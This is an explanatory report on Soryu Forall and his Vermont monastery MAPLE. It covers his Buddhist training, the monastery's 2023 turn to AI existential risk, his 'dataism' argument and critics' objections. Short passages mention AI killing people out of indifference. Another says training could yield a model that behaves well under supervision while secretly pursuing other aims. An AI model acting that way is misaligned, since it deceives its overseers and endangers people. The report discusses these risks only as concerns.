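# Soryu Forall and the MAPLE monastery on AI and existential risk

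## Who Soryu Forall is, what MAPLE is, and which talks exist

Soryu Forall is an American Buddhist teacher and the founder of the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a residential training centre in Lowell, in far northern Vermont. For its first decade or so, his organisation taught mindfulness and leadership. Since 2023 it has focused on artificial intelligence, which Forall regards as a danger to all life on Earth and a fundamentally religious problem.

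An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Forall extends the concern to other species. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue aims that are good for those it affects. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

### Training and standing as a teacher

Forall grew up in South Burlington, Vermont, as Teal Scott, and the organisation's tax filing for 2022 still listed him as president under that name. In a profile from about 2013, he told Kathryn Flagg of the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that he left Williams College after a year, at 18, and went to Japan to find a place where he could "ask questions full time". He said he wanted a way out of the unexamined beliefs that, in his view, even people who call themselves secular hold, and that he had not been looking for a religion.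 He later returned to Williams and earned a degree in economics.

The fullest account of Forall's monastic years accompanies a podcast interview, The Integral Stage's *THE SOUL OF A.I. #1*. He was ordained in 1998 at Sogen Temple in Japan under the Zen master Shodo Harada, and trained there for five years. He then trained at Hemis Gompa, a Tibetan monastery in northern India, and at Xue Feng Si, a monastery in eastern China of the Chan school, from which Zen descends. In southern India he served as head monk of the Sariputta Ambedkar Monastery and led peaceful protests against caste. Ambedkar Buddhism is named after B. R. Ambedkar, who came from the bottom of the caste system and turned to Buddhism as a way out of it. The description of an older interview, the Secular Buddhist Association's *Episode 227*, lists the same four monasteries and adds several Lakota ceremonies. Guests usually supply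 such notes themselves, so the agreement is only weak corroboration.

None of these biographies mentions technical training in AI. Forall speaks about AI as a contemplative teacher, so listeners deciding how far to trust him need to know his credentials in that role. In Zen, the customary credential is dharma transmission, a teacher's formal recognition of a student as a successor. Each successor can recognise others, and the tradition traces this lineage back to the Buddha, though its early links are legendary.

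The report that Forall lacks transmission comes from a forum discussion beneath *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, a post by a former resident who writes as Herschel. One commenter, Gordon, a Zen practitioner who has met Forall several times, described the steps in the Soto school. A student first takes sixteen precepts and receives a robe and a new name. Those who train as priests have a second ceremony, and some later gain permission to give the precepts to others. Full transmission comes after that, and only then can a teacher make new heirs. In the Rinzai school, where Forall trained, teachers receive a comparable seal of approval after completing the curriculum of koans, the paradoxical phrases that Rinzai students meditate on.

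To the best of Gordon's knowledge, Forall received "some limited permission to teach" but not transmission. That is compatible with his ordination, since ordination in Zen requires a commitment to the tradition but no proof of understanding. Gordon was sure that Forall had taken the precepts, because Forall has a dharma name, but did not know whether he had become a priest. All of this is one informed outsider's understanding, and Gordon suggested asking Forall.

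Another participant in the same discussion thought that Forall's permission to teach came from Shinzen Young, a well-known meditation teacher with whom he worked closely for years. This commenter pointed out that many Western Buddhist teachers have no transmission, and that Young has authorised at least one other such teacher without objection. The commenter found it odd, however, that Forall teaches outside the lineage that ordained him and has never given up his robes. Herschel says that MAPLE has no Zen lineage-holders and takes care not to present itself as Zen, although it practises Rinzai "in spirit". The Integral Stage, which interviewed Forall, nevertheless introduces him as "an ordained Zen monk".

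In Japan, transmission often serves to hand a temple from father to son, and Gordon concedes that teachers who have it have also done wrong. The gap still matters to him because awakening, as Zen understands it, can be a harrowing process in which students rely heavily on their teacher, and transmission at least means that another qualified teacher has vouched for that teacher. Without it, a teacher has what Gordon calls charismatic authority, meaning that he leads because people choose to follow him. Young might have served as a looser outside check, but a former resident reports in a long critical letter published in 2026 that formal ties between Young and MAPLE ended after a dispute in about 2022.

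### From school lessons to a monastery

Published accounts date MAPLE's founding to either 2008 or 2011, and William & Mary's *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a page from a college project on American Buddhism, gives both dates. Forall returned to Vermont from Asia in 2008. The 2011 date belongs to the Center for Mindful Learning, the charity that is MAPLE's legal entity. Suozzo's *Vermont Nonprofit Navigator*, a database of charity filings, lists the Center as tax-exempt since September 2011.

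Neither year marks the opening of a monastery in Lowell. In about 2013 the Center was still working out of the Quaker meeting house in Burlington. Annie Lowrey (2023) wrote in her Atlantic article *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending* that Forall had founded the monastery "a decade ago", which would suggest a third date. The accounts that Suozzo collected also show that assets rose from about $288,000 in 2016 to nearly $1.6 million in 2017, while liabilities rose from $101 to more than $1.1 million. That looks like the purchase of a large property on credit, though the summary figures do not identify one.

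The Center's first big project was software for schools. According to Flagg, it spent two years and $200,000 on a program that led pupils through short mindfulness exercises, and charged one Vermont elementary school $50 per classroom a year for it. Office referrals for bad behaviour at that school fell from 78 in six months of the 2010 school year to 13 in the same period of 2012. The principal was delighted, but there was no comparison school, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the software. Forall was at ease with technology then. When asked whether it made people distracted and unhappy, he answered that people had designed it and could "design it to be something better".

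A residential programme grew up alongside the school work. When Vincent Horn interviewed Forall for Buddhist Geeks' *Awakening Is the End of All Feedback Loops*, he presented it as a "modern monastery" for people who wanted to combine awakening with responsibility. Over time the residential programme became the main activity, and its purpose was to train leaders. MAPLE became the first community in a network called CEDAR, the Community for the Experience and Development of Awakening and Responsibility, which also had a Californian branch named Oak, since closed, and a Canadian one named Willow. Willow was just starting in 2020. An early notice, the Monastic Academy's *Willow Three Month Intensive*, invited five people to join an experiment in "neo-monastic system design", with training in meditation, emotional healing, sense-making and ethics. Its mission statement was about producing wise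 and loving leaders and did not mention AI.

### The daily round

MAPLE trains its residents six days a week, all year. Developmental Spaces' *Monastic Academy* quotes the daily schedule from MAPLE's website. The day starts with chanting and meditation at 4:40 a.m., followed by an hour of exercise and a silent breakfast. Residents then work for the charity or practise intensively until lunch. After lunch they do chores, have a few free hours, and then work or practise again. They meditate together at seven in the evening, and the closing chants end at about nine.

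According to the 2026 letter, the community holds a silent retreat for about one week each month. During the retreat, residents meditate for most of the day, see Forall alone for an interview nearly every day, and hear him speak for an hour and a half to two hours at night. A few residents each year also spend one to three months in a solitary cabin.

William & Mary lists several ways to live at MAPLE. People on the training programme pay no set fee, though MAPLE encourages them to give what they think the experience was worth. They get two vegan meals a day, 20 days of holiday a year and one retreat off. Coworkers meditate twice a day, work on their own projects and contribute money. There is also a residency for people who want to build beneficial AI systems.

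### The turn to AI

MAPLE changed decisively in spring 2023. According to the former resident who wrote the 2026 letter, and who lived there at the time, Forall narrowed the curriculum, mission and strategy to AI and the eventual creation of a benevolent superintelligence. The letter describes the decision as sudden and Forall's alone. That account of how the change happened is one person's testimony, but the change itself is not in doubt. Lowrey, writing that same year, described Forall pacing the meditation hall and lecturing residents on the coming dominance of artificial superintelligence. A French weekly reprinted her article in August 2023 as *Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* ("The monk awaiting an 'AI god'"). The library abstract for the reprint said, without giving names or numbers, that many experts listened to Forall and went on retreat at his monastery.

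AI had been on the agenda before that, though it is hard to say how prominently. Cause IQ's *Monastic Academy*, a summary of the organisation's tax filing for 2022, lists a programme area on existential risk that included training for AI safety researchers and work with cryptocurrency experts "to make money ethical". Revenue that year was $993,342, more than twice the 2017 figure. If the filing is accurate, the AI work had begun by the end of 2022, some months before the announcement. But the tax authorities did not receive it until November 2023, so whoever wrote the description may already have had the new mission in mind. Still, the former resident's recollection that AI took up more of Forall's talks each year supports the filing.

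The older programme continued. In March 2026 the Monastic Academy issued a press release for a touring "Mobile Monastery", with workshops in meditation, leadership, movement and nature connection, and stops in Massachusetts, Vermont and Montreal. The notice for a Monastic Academy open day in Lowell lists much the same activities, but also describes the place as one where people work on existential risk from AI.

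The community has clearly shrunk since the change, though the exact size of the decline is uncertain because the available counts may not all cover the same categories of people. The former resident found around thirty people there in May 2020, puts the peak at about 35, and counted roughly ten full-time residents by mid-2026. Lowrey saw two dozen in 2023. An undated tally by William & Mary lists nine residents, ten "villagers" and Forall.

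### The public recordings

Forall discusses AI in a handful of recordings. Some are interviews on other people's podcasts. The most recent is Shane Simonsen's interview in *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, an episode of the podcast Recombination Nation. MAPLE produced others, including a short video on its YouTube channel and the Monastic Academy's *Buddhism for AI* (2025), conceived as a podcast series.

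| Date | Recording | Host | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | "The Soul of A.I." no. 1 | Layman Pascal, The Integral Stage | Not listed | The worship of data as a new religion; existential risk; a proposed "Artificial Wisdom" system |
| 27 September 2024 | "AI & The State of the World", episode 1 | MAPLE | About 16 minutes | The danger the human mind poses to life on Earth |
| October 2024 | The Metagame no. 28 | The Metagame podcast | – | Conversation with Forall |
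| 4 January 2025 | "Buddhism for AI", episode 1 | Monastic Academy | 49 minutes | What artificial intelligence is |
| 2026 | Recombination Nation | Simonsen | Not listed | Buddhism, monasteries and existential threats |

Both of MAPLE's own series have numbered episodes, which implies that more were planned, but a podcast directory lists only the first episode of "Buddhism for AI". The channel also released a ten-minute video about Forall's life in October 2024 and a talk on the "meaning crisis" that December. Recordings from before the turn to AI are useful mainly as background. They include interviews for Buddhist Geeks and the Secular Buddhist Association, and *Manufactured Awakenings*, a conversation about how awakening might make people useful in a crisis and how easily people fool themselves about the depth of their own insight.

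Transcripts are scarcer. The podcast pages for "The Soul of A.I.", "Buddhism for AI" and Recombination Nation have short descriptions but no transcripts. According to the former resident, MAPLE records all of Forall's talks to residents but keeps most of them private, and the private talks are harsher in tone and sometimes contradict the public ones. The 2026 letter links to audio and transcripts of two talks, and its author plans to release more.

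## Forall's case that AI is a religious problem

Forall's full argument about AI must be pieced together from one reported talk, short descriptions of his recordings and his students' writing. He starts with a claim about history, moves to one about the human mind, and concludes that engineering alone cannot make AI safe. In 2026, one of his students stated the conclusion on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers try to work out how to do the most good. The student wrote that "the whole of the AI problem is religious," and so the whole of the solution is too.

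### From the first stories to AI

Forall told the history in a talk to residents that Lowrey heard in 2023. He started with the cognitive revolution seventy thousand years ago, when humans learned to communicate in stories and so could make art and conceive of gods. The Buddha lived twenty-five hundred years ago, he said, and a few people began to get free of stories and of ignorance. The scientific and industrial revolutions began the "utter decimation of life on this planet" three hundred years ago. He said humanity has "exponentially destroyed life on the same curve as we have exponentially increased ...". He described AI as the latest of these revolutions and called the people in Silicon Valley who made it "crazy suicide wizards".

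Forall measures progress by the state of all life because, according to the notes to his interview with Simonsen, he teaches that ethics starts with protecting living things from destruction. Someone who counted only human health and comfort would judge the last three hundred years very differently.

The history begins with stories because Forall thinks the trouble lies in them. In his view, an untrained mind takes its own stories for the truth and acts on them. He put this harshly in a 2020 talk to newcomers on a retreat in California, telling them, "Whatever model we may hold, it isn't true," and that the mind they had lived by was "not trustworthy". The 2026 letter's author has released a transcript of the talk. Forall's 2024 video on AI also begins with the danger in the human mind.

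The student's forum post gives an everyday example of what training the mind involves. Forall's first words to the student, about mopping the main hall, were "The mop is too dry." It was pushing the dust around instead of picking it up. The student concluded that intention shapes every action, even those that seem mechanical. In the student's view, people who think mathematics or a well-designed system is exempt "couldn't be more wrong", because their choice to use the system carries an intention they have not noticed.

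If that is right, AI cannot be a neutral tool. People decide what to build and what to reward it for, and if they have never examined their own aims, the machine will pursue those aims with more power. Forall told the residents that they had "no reason" to expect AI to treat humans as special and keep them alive. His history suggests a comparison with other species, which humans did not spare once they had power over them. This does not explain why an AI would kill people. Writers on alignment usually point out that an AI with almost any large goal would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people live on, so it could kill them out of indifference.

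Forall argues that AI's builders don't stop because they are serving a religion without knowing it. He calls this religion dataism, a term the historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized, and it treats data and data processing as the highest value. The Integral Stage's notes to his interview describe it as an emerging, fanatical religion whose followers feel compelled to summon a digital superintelligence, or deity, at all costs. An engineer could laugh at that description and still fit it, and the evidence would be that the engineer keeps building something that might kill everyone and cannot say what would justify stopping.

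Forall concludes from this that technical alignment work only helps if someone knows which aims are good. In an online discussion, a defender of MAPLE described talking to serious mathematicians who thought they had a promising approach to alignment but were confused about what is good. This person wrote that mathematics can express wholesome and unwholesome aims equally well, and that MAPLE exists to help with what mathematics leaves out. The student argues in the post that AI needs a new religion to guide it, in "a new formulation" of what the Buddha discovered, and that monasteries have historically done this kind of work best. MAPLE's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has the tagline "Building a religion for AI".

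This last step is the weakest. A problem's cure can be a different kind of thing from its cause. Careless driving causes crashes, for example, and seat belts save lives in them without making anyone more careful. Forall's side can answer that a company with perfect control over its AI would use it for whatever the company already wanted. That is a serious point, and it shows that control is not sufficient, but control could still be useful, and whatever must be added to it need not be a religion.

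### How Daniel Thorson put it to a general audience

The most accessible version of the case comes from Daniel Thorson, a podcaster and former Occupy activist who was living at MAPLE in 2023 and calls Forall his teacher. Manda Scott interviewed him that year for Accidental Gods' *Giving Birth to an Alien Intelligence*. Thorson told her at the start that he had no training in machine learning. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is autonomous and improves itself. He did not know whether it was possible, because he found people on both sides persuasive, but if it was, he expected it within ten to twenty years.

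Scott asked whose values such a system would have, and Thorson said the programmers'. He then raised what he called "the human alignment problem", which is that people have not agreed on what is worth wanting, so there is nothing settled to align an AI with. He had talked to some of the engineers and said they "can't help but do it". He thought rivalry between companies explained part of this, especially among executives, but that the engineers mostly needed to know whether the thing could be built. Thorson was making Forall's point about dataism in everyday language.

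Thorson did something similar with the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. He said that society already works like that, turning nature into money, which has no value in itself, and that AI will speed this up. He did not want people to become more productive "until we get clear about what's worth producing". This version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or on seventy thousand years of history, and plenty of environmentalists with no interest in Buddhism would agree with it.

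His example of how aims pass from people to machines was the AI tutor. Companies were racing to build tutors that would accompany a child constantly, read the child's pulse and pupils, and find exactly the words that would persuade the child. Thorson said their designers mean well. But most public schools already aim to produce good participants in the economy, and a tutor with the same aim would pursue it more effectively, perhaps until children trusted it more than any living adult.

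This led Forall to what he is "most terrified of", a system of control so complete that nobody inside could find even "a little peekhole through it". Everyone might still be alive in such a world, but it is a natural worst case for a Buddhist teacher because people who cannot notice that they are deluded cannot wake up. Thorson's worst case was machines that spread across the universe and turn everything into computers, with no awareness anywhere.

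As a remedy, Forall proposed that people who do not work on AI deepen their own humanity and talk to one another about what they are, "a conversation at a time". He was starting a temporary church for this purpose because he had come to think that only the sacred could hold all the emotion the crisis would release.

### The cyborgregore, artificial wisdom and the world as a monastery

MAPLE's own remedy is stranger, and the only source for some of it is a letter from one former resident.

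In occult writing, an egregore is a collective mind that arises from a group of people. Forall's circle uses the term "cyborgregore" for a collective mind formed by AI systems and the people closely involved with them. In a modest reading, "mind" is a figure of speech. Markets and bureaucracies regularly do things that none of their members chose, and a company whose staff and software agents constantly respond to one another could do the same. The stronger reading is that the cyborgregore really is a mind, with its own experiences, and that someone could in principle contact it.

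The Integral Stage lists the cyborgregore among the subjects of its interview, together with the possibility of an "Artificial Wisdom system to temper, balance, and constructively direct AI". This description gives the system's purpose but not its design, and the projects visible on MAPLE's code page do not explain the design either. They include two conventional engineering projects, a guide to logical induction (a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved) and a copy of software for running a language model in less memory.

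MAPLE describes its aims to outsiders in general terms, such as creating AI that will "genuinely care for all life" (in the notes to the interview with Simonsen) and "trustworthy systems for human and artificial intelligence" (in the directory entry at Developmental Spaces). Forall was bolder in MAPLE's quarterly report for summer 2025, which the 2026 letter quotes. He wrote that global problems can be solved only by an organisation whose ideology lets people grieve fully enough for "the global mind" to realise wisdom, and that "maybe that's just one organization". Journalists have been bolder still. *Do we need to build an AI god?*, a news story for schools in The Day, introduced Forall as a man who thinks it is time "to hand the reins to a higher power".

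According to the former resident, in spring 2023 Forall made MAPLE's goal a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery" and liberate all beings. Some residents objected to this aim, and others joked that in practice it would mean turning Forall's mind into an AI god.

If the report is accurate, the aim is in tension with the fear that Thorson described. A monastery orders its members' time, attention and speech for the sake of awakening, and people can accept that because they chose to enter and can leave, but nobody could leave a world that had become a monastery. Forall could say that the two cases are opposites, since dataism would trap minds in a simulation and a monastery exists to free them. But the people inside would have to trust that they were being freed, and the engineers of a perfect simulation would presumably tell them that too.

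According to the letter, MAPLE has developed a teaching about the nature of AI that it keeps from outsiders. Forall reportedly claimed that he entered a samadhi, a state of deep meditative absorption, and read the mind of the global cyborgregore with the powers that spiritual masters supposedly use to read people's minds. He is also said to have told the community that AI systems are "definitely suffering", and to teach that only MAPLE can cultivate the collective mind needed for a "cyborg guru", which would lead other cyborgregores towards wisdom and compassion. The author left MAPLE in September 2023 and dates this teaching to after that, so the account probably relies on recordings or secondhand reports.

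No agreed test exists for whether an AI system can suffer. Even the Zen teacher who ordained an AI system said in Tricycle's *AI and Ethics* that it was not a sentient being "as we know", though "not just an appliance either".

Thorson's view in 2023 was close to the opposite of the one the letter attributes to Forall. He told Scott that language models have no soul and no contact with reality, and that they "aren't the kinds of things that have knowledge". The teaching may have changed after that interview, or Thorson may have been speaking only for himself. One could also hold that a single model feels nothing while the collective mind around it suffers. The case that AI is dangerous does not depend on whether it can feel, because an unfeeling machine could do all the harm that Forall fears. The remedy is more open to doubt, because if Forall's knowledge of what AI needs comes from contact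 in meditation, nobody without the same attainment can check it.

### Objections and replies

The shared curve is weak evidence of causation. Any two things that have grown fast for three centuries will appear to track each other, and population, energy use and trade all grew while species disappeared. The meaning of "intelligence" is also unclear. Individuals are surely not exponentially cleverer than people were in 1700, so Forall must mean shared knowledge and tools, in which case the curve mostly shows that more powerful tools do more damage. Shared knowledge and tools also help repair some damage, as when chemists worked out that certain refrigerants and spray gases were destroying the ozone layer and governments agreed to phase them out.

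Forall could drop the curve and keep his argument. In his account, the damage comes from the intentions of untrained minds and intelligence only extends their reach, so a wiser mind with the same tools would do good on the same scale. But competition could also explain the damage. Thorson himself told Scott that whoever develops AGI first "wins the game". If so, each company has a reason to hurry whatever its staff's intentions, and a saint who ran one would face the same competitors. A former AI fellow at MAPLE answered a similar worry in an online discussion, arguing that religions are how people coordinate in very large numbers, so a shared one might weaken the incentives as well as change minds. Perhaps, but Buddhists had been training minds for more than two thousand years when the industrial revolution came, which may be why the student's post calls for a new formulation.

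The word "religion" also has two senses in this argument. When Forall says that AI builders have a religion, he means a framework for understanding what is real and what matters. The former resident reports that he lectures on humanism and materialism as modern religions, which is the same usage. His student thanks effective altruism and Buddhism together as "two ethics-focused religions". In this broad sense nearly everyone has a religion, and it follows only that AI will embody some set of values and that those values should be good. Secular alignment researchers already believe this. MAPLE proposes a religion in the narrower sense, with vows, teachers, chanting and a founder, and that proposal needs a separate argument.

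Part of the argument comes from the former AI fellow, who wrote that secular systems present themselves as plain fact but contain unstated values. On this view, people who start from the premise that only matter is real end up treating love and friendship as transactions. If no starting point is neutral, the honest course is to choose a religion openly. The example of the student's mop suggests the rest of the argument, which is that values held only as opinions are unreliable and people need daily practice to act on them consistently.

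Writers with no stake in MAPLE accept some of Forall's diagnosis. *Why Buddhism and AI?* calls Buddhism one of the best ways to bring wisdom into the conversation about AI, and observes that people who start talking about the subject soon find themselves "in the territory of religion". The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* argues that critical scholarship on AI needs the study of religion. Neither point requires a new faith, and other Buddhists have found different ways to work on AI. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future of AI* (2025) profiled several. Emmett Shear's company Softmax builds AI agents and draws on śūnyatā, the Buddhist idea that nothing exists independently, to think about them. Thomas Doctor, who directs the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves in Nepal, sees an overlap between awakening and the pursuit of superintelligence.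 His institute includes biologists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists as well as experts on religion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole solution is religious.

The deepest disagreement is over whether insight into the mind can settle what is good. Even if years of meditation show someone how craving produces suffering, that fact about minds does not determine how to weigh a human life against the survival of another species, or how much freedom to give up for the sake of awakening. An AI that acted for all beings would face such choices constantly. Philosophers usually trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume.

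Thorson replied that people can learn to perceive goodness. He compared it to geometry, whose truths exist even though someone with no training fails to see them. The former AI fellow understood MAPLE to be denying that Hume's gap exists, and wanted to see tests that could prove the denial wrong. A commenter on *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, similarly asked whether people could experiment with the practices "without having the bottom line already written" and accept the results whether or not they agreed with scripture. Another commenter answered that this was roughly how they had come to think there was something to Buddhism. They had tried meditation after hearing that science showed it to be beneficial, although the Buddhist claims about the self sounded weird to them. That is a fair answer about meditation and suffering, but it doesn't settle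 what anyone ought to do.

The comparison with geometry is weakest when two people perceive different things, because geometers who disagree can go through the proof together. Thorson told Scott that "our bodies know what is good". The former resident recalls a woman who told Forall that her entire body was rejecting what he said, and a later lecture in which Forall said she was simply attached to her feelings.

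## How a monastery might lower AI risk, and why critics doubt it

MAPLE has acted on Forall's argument most directly by bringing people who build AI to live at the monastery. According to William & Mary, MAPLE's AI residency lasts at least a month, and participants must attend the sitting and chanting every morning and evening. People with doctorates in AI offer mentoring, sometimes for a fee. The residency costs $1,500 to $2,500 a month, but that includes a living stipend as well as housing, so it is unclear how much residents actually paid.

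MAPLE has also had AI fellows. One of them later explained the monastery's strategy in an online discussion. The fellow remembered asking the students why they believed that cultivating the mind was the key, but did not mention a technical project.

None of these accounts gives the number of AI residents or fellows. Herschel, the former resident whose 2025 LessWrong post started that discussion, referred to "the one actual AI researcher there". Herschel lived at MAPLE from 2019 to 2021 and for six months in 2022, then worked for it remotely throughout 2023, so could easily have missed people who came for a month.

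Lowrey wrote in 2023 that "a number of important researchers" think it matters what Forall thinks about AI. But a researcher could admire Forall, spend a silent week at the monastery and return to the same project. Better evidence of his influence would be researchers who could name a decision they made differently afterwards.

### What the residents have written

MAPLE's technical work is easier to judge. Its GitHub profile hosts code for a guide that explains logical induction to software engineers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, published the method in 2016 to fill a gap in ordinary probability theory. The theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. For example, a computer can hold the full definition of a long calculation and still have to guess the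 answer until it finishes.

Logical induction treats such guesses as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement is a contract that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Simulated traders buy contracts that look cheap and sell those that look expensive. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, and those prices serve as probabilities. Alignment theorists care about this because an AI reasoning about its own future behaviour, like the computer with the long calculation, may have its own code but cannot run all of it in advance.

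The guide covers a real topic in alignment theory, but it teaches a method other people invented, and a software engineer could have written it without meditating.

A mathematician at MAPLE has connected the two kinds of work more closely. Meyers (2026), in *Taking a break from math to do monastic training*, told an online forum for category theorists that their subject could help stop technology from destroying the biosphere. Category theory lets mathematicians build new abstractions for exactly what they want to describe, and Meyers hopes to use it to give science and engineering new foundations. Bad foundations could be worse than the present ones, so he is training his mind before attempting the work. He invited others to join a three-month cohort at the monastery. He is concerned with ecology more than AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI researcher who has the technical knowledge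 and hopes to become fit to use it.

### From the meditation hall to the AI industry

Herschel's post, *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, explains the reasoning behind MAPLE's approach. It argues that the incentives in AI point towards disaster and nobody seems able to choose otherwise, so finding a way out may take people of very unusual virtue and skill. Monasteries have produced saints before, but existing monasteries are conservative and premodern. MAPLE is trying to produce saints who understand existential risk.

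When a commenter asked how saints would help, Herschel, who was explaining MAPLE's model without endorsing it, named three possibilities. Saints could use their wisdom to solve technical alignment, which Herschel called "mostly just silly". They could spread their wisdom through the technology industry and purify its culture from the inside, which Herschel thought unlikely but more plausible. Or they could "somehow" resolve the incentives of the AI race, within and between countries. Herschel did not suggest how they would do this.

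The former AI fellow described a more specific plan to design a trustworthy religion and then offer it to "cyborgs", people who use AI so closely in their work that it becomes an extension of their brains. On this view, MAPLE is still in the "design phase" and is not yet trying to grow. The plan assumes that AI will improve gradually. Cyborgs would become more competent than everyone else, but also lonely and confused as software came to understand them better than their friends do. They would look for a new religion, and because they would hold so much power, the future would depend on how kind and wise that religion made them.

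The 2026 letter, *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, reports goals on the same scale, including founding the next world religion and opening 500 centres.

The fellow also found the approach interesting because it was "uncorrelated with other approaches". This is a reasonable argument for a small bet, because if most alignment researchers share a blind spot, a few people who think differently could be valuable even if they will probably fail. But the same argument applies equally well to many other eccentric groups, so MAPLE still has to show that its own training is useful.

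### Whether the training makes people wiser

Herschel's best evidence that a monastery could help is historical. People seem to have invented monasticism independently at least three times, each time with robes, chanting and vows of poverty. Some of these institutions have lasted for millennia, and a small but fairly steady minority of their members have shown virtue that people in other cultures can recognise.

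One commenter answered that people have independently invented oppressive institutions hundreds of times, and that those also "work" for whoever is in charge. The commenter added that people may admire monks only because religion shaped their idea of virtue. The admiration for monks across cultures partly answers that objection, but monasteries may also attract unusually good people, in which case they deserve less credit than they get. Herschel also doubted MAPLE's results, judging that it had produced few "micro-saints" and that its advanced students seemed "lopsided".

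Research on meditation is somewhat more encouraging. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) reviewed work that links sustained practice to better attention and emotional regulation, and in some studies to greater compassion, particularly when the practice includes moral reflection. They are sympathetic to the idea that contemplation can make minds better, but they warn that changes in how advanced meditators experience the self "do not guarantee moral behavior" and that people can misuse contemplative insights. They want much more research on whether meditators treat others better.

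Compassion would also not be enough for the job, since a kind person who doesn't understand AI could easily back the wrong policy. Shinzen Young, the meditation teacher who once worked closely with Forall, thinks enough training in both contemplation and reasoning can merge the two skills. According to the summary of his view in Awakin's *Call Nuggets*, they remain separate for most people, and a great meditator may reason badly. If that's right, MAPLE's best prospects are people like Meyers, who arrive with years of technical training.

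The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that taught reasoning skills partly in the hope of reducing AI risk, is a secular comparison. A retrospective raised in the LessWrong discussion concluded that CFAR had made less progress than people might have hoped. Its main explanation was that people who run such programmes easily drift towards offering whatever students respond well to, because that is easier and more immediately rewarding than testing which methods work. Forall's private talks are reportedly harsh, which suggests that he isn't trying to please his residents, but this doesn't show that his methods work.

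A fair test would compare people who trained at MAPLE with applicants it turned away by lottery. Outside judges who did not know who had trained there could assess how both groups handled difficult decisions several years later. With about ten full-time residents, MAPLE would need a very long time to produce a large enough sample, so bigger monasteries may have to run such a test first.

### Whether wise people would gain influence

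The commenter who had asked about saints thought that people who inspire others have almost never started out in a school that teaches people to be inspiring. Even if MAPLE's training works, its graduates still wouldn't be famous, powerful or especially skilled.

Herschel replied to the first point that many religious leaders did train in established institutions, and that musicians get coaching in every aspect of performance. These examples show that training and influence can go together. But a newly trained priest inherits a congregation and a hierarchy, which MAPLE cannot give its trainees.

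The monastery could get round this by recruiting people who already have influence. Monastic Academy's *Becoming a MAPLE Steward* tells applicants to its service programme that the monastery is looking for "a natural leader who has already achieved a lot in the world". On Voices with Vervaeke's *The Monastic Academy w/ Seishin*, a MAPLE teacher also explained that people train for a period and then go back out to serve the world.

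That plan makes sense, but a capable person who spends years in a monastery isn't doing other work during that time. *EA Buddhism Monastic Academy* is by a student who had previously put together a team to run an AI safety camp and helped people find jobs in effective altruism. Training may have made the student better at such work, or it may have removed a useful organiser from the field.

Buddhists can also get into AI without going through a monastery like MAPLE. Religion News Service profiled Chris Scammell, whose faith grew after a college programme in India. He spent three years at the AI safety company Conjecture, where he became chief operating officer, and in August 2025 he publicly launched the Buddhism and AI Initiative to bring practitioners, technologists and researchers together. He said that "relative nobodies" like him and his friends had been able to contribute a lot to AI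 safety in a short time. His experience weakens the objection that unknown people cannot make a difference, and suggests that the quickest way for a Buddhist to influence the industry is to take a job in it.

MAPLE's ideas spread a little beyond the monastery. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0*, an account of a retreat with several sessions on AI safety, lists a participant's talk about his time there. A new religion might start to spread through talks like this, but people also tell their friends about any interesting place they have been.

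Forall may be an obstacle with this audience. One commenter watched a couple of his videos and was shocked that he called secular humanism the "religion that rules the world" without describing it in a way any humanist would recognise or wondering why it had become so powerful. Herschel, who is more sympathetic, agreed that Forall handles such arguments badly. Engineers who hold the views he describes will notice this too. Another commenter compared MAPLE unfavourably with Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries, who at least went to the peasants and told them they could change their condition.

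Replying to Meyers, a participant called V Slicer raised a deeper doubt by asking why anyone should look for the best ideology to spread instead of changing social relations directly. V Slicer argued that those relations prevent most people from living like monks, and that Buddhism has sometimes adapted to them. V Slicer gave the example of Uchiyama Gudō, a Japanese priest who criticised Buddhist leaders for using karma to justify low social position. The Sōtō Zen school stripped him of his priesthood and restored it only in 1993, long after his death. Meyers answered that ideology and social relations each have to change for the other to change, and that ideology should come first because that is where free choice lies.

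Applied to an AI company, V Slicer's worry would be that staff take up meditation without changing when the product ships. MAPLE could respond by tracking whether its alumni ever persuade their employers to give up something profitable. A few well-documented cases would support its argument better than a long list of famous visitors.

### Whether AI lacks good values or good technique

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether the bodhisattva vow, the promise to work for the awakening of all beings, could underlie AI. According to *Why Buddhism and AI?*, Altman joked that Kornfield should write ten pages on what the collective values should be and how everyone should live, and "we'd have the system just do that".

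The joke shows that the two sides are addressing different problems. MAPLE would say that hardly anyone is fit to write the ten pages, while many alignment researchers would say that the hard part is getting the system to do what the pages say. These researchers worry that training could produce a model that behaves well under supervision while pursuing something else, which better pages would not prevent. Herschel sides mostly with the researchers and does not expect the "direct apprehension of goodness" to solve alignment.

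Laukkonen and colleagues try to turn contemplative values into a technique. They start from four Buddhist principles and give each a job inside an AI system:

| Principle | Intended effect on the AI |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | It monitors itself and notices when it has formed a harmful subgoal |
| Emptiness | It treats its goals and beliefs as approximate, so it does not fix on one of them at any cost |
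| Non-duality | It stops drawing a hard line between itself and others, which makes conflict less natural |
| Boundless care | It tries to reduce the suffering of all beings |

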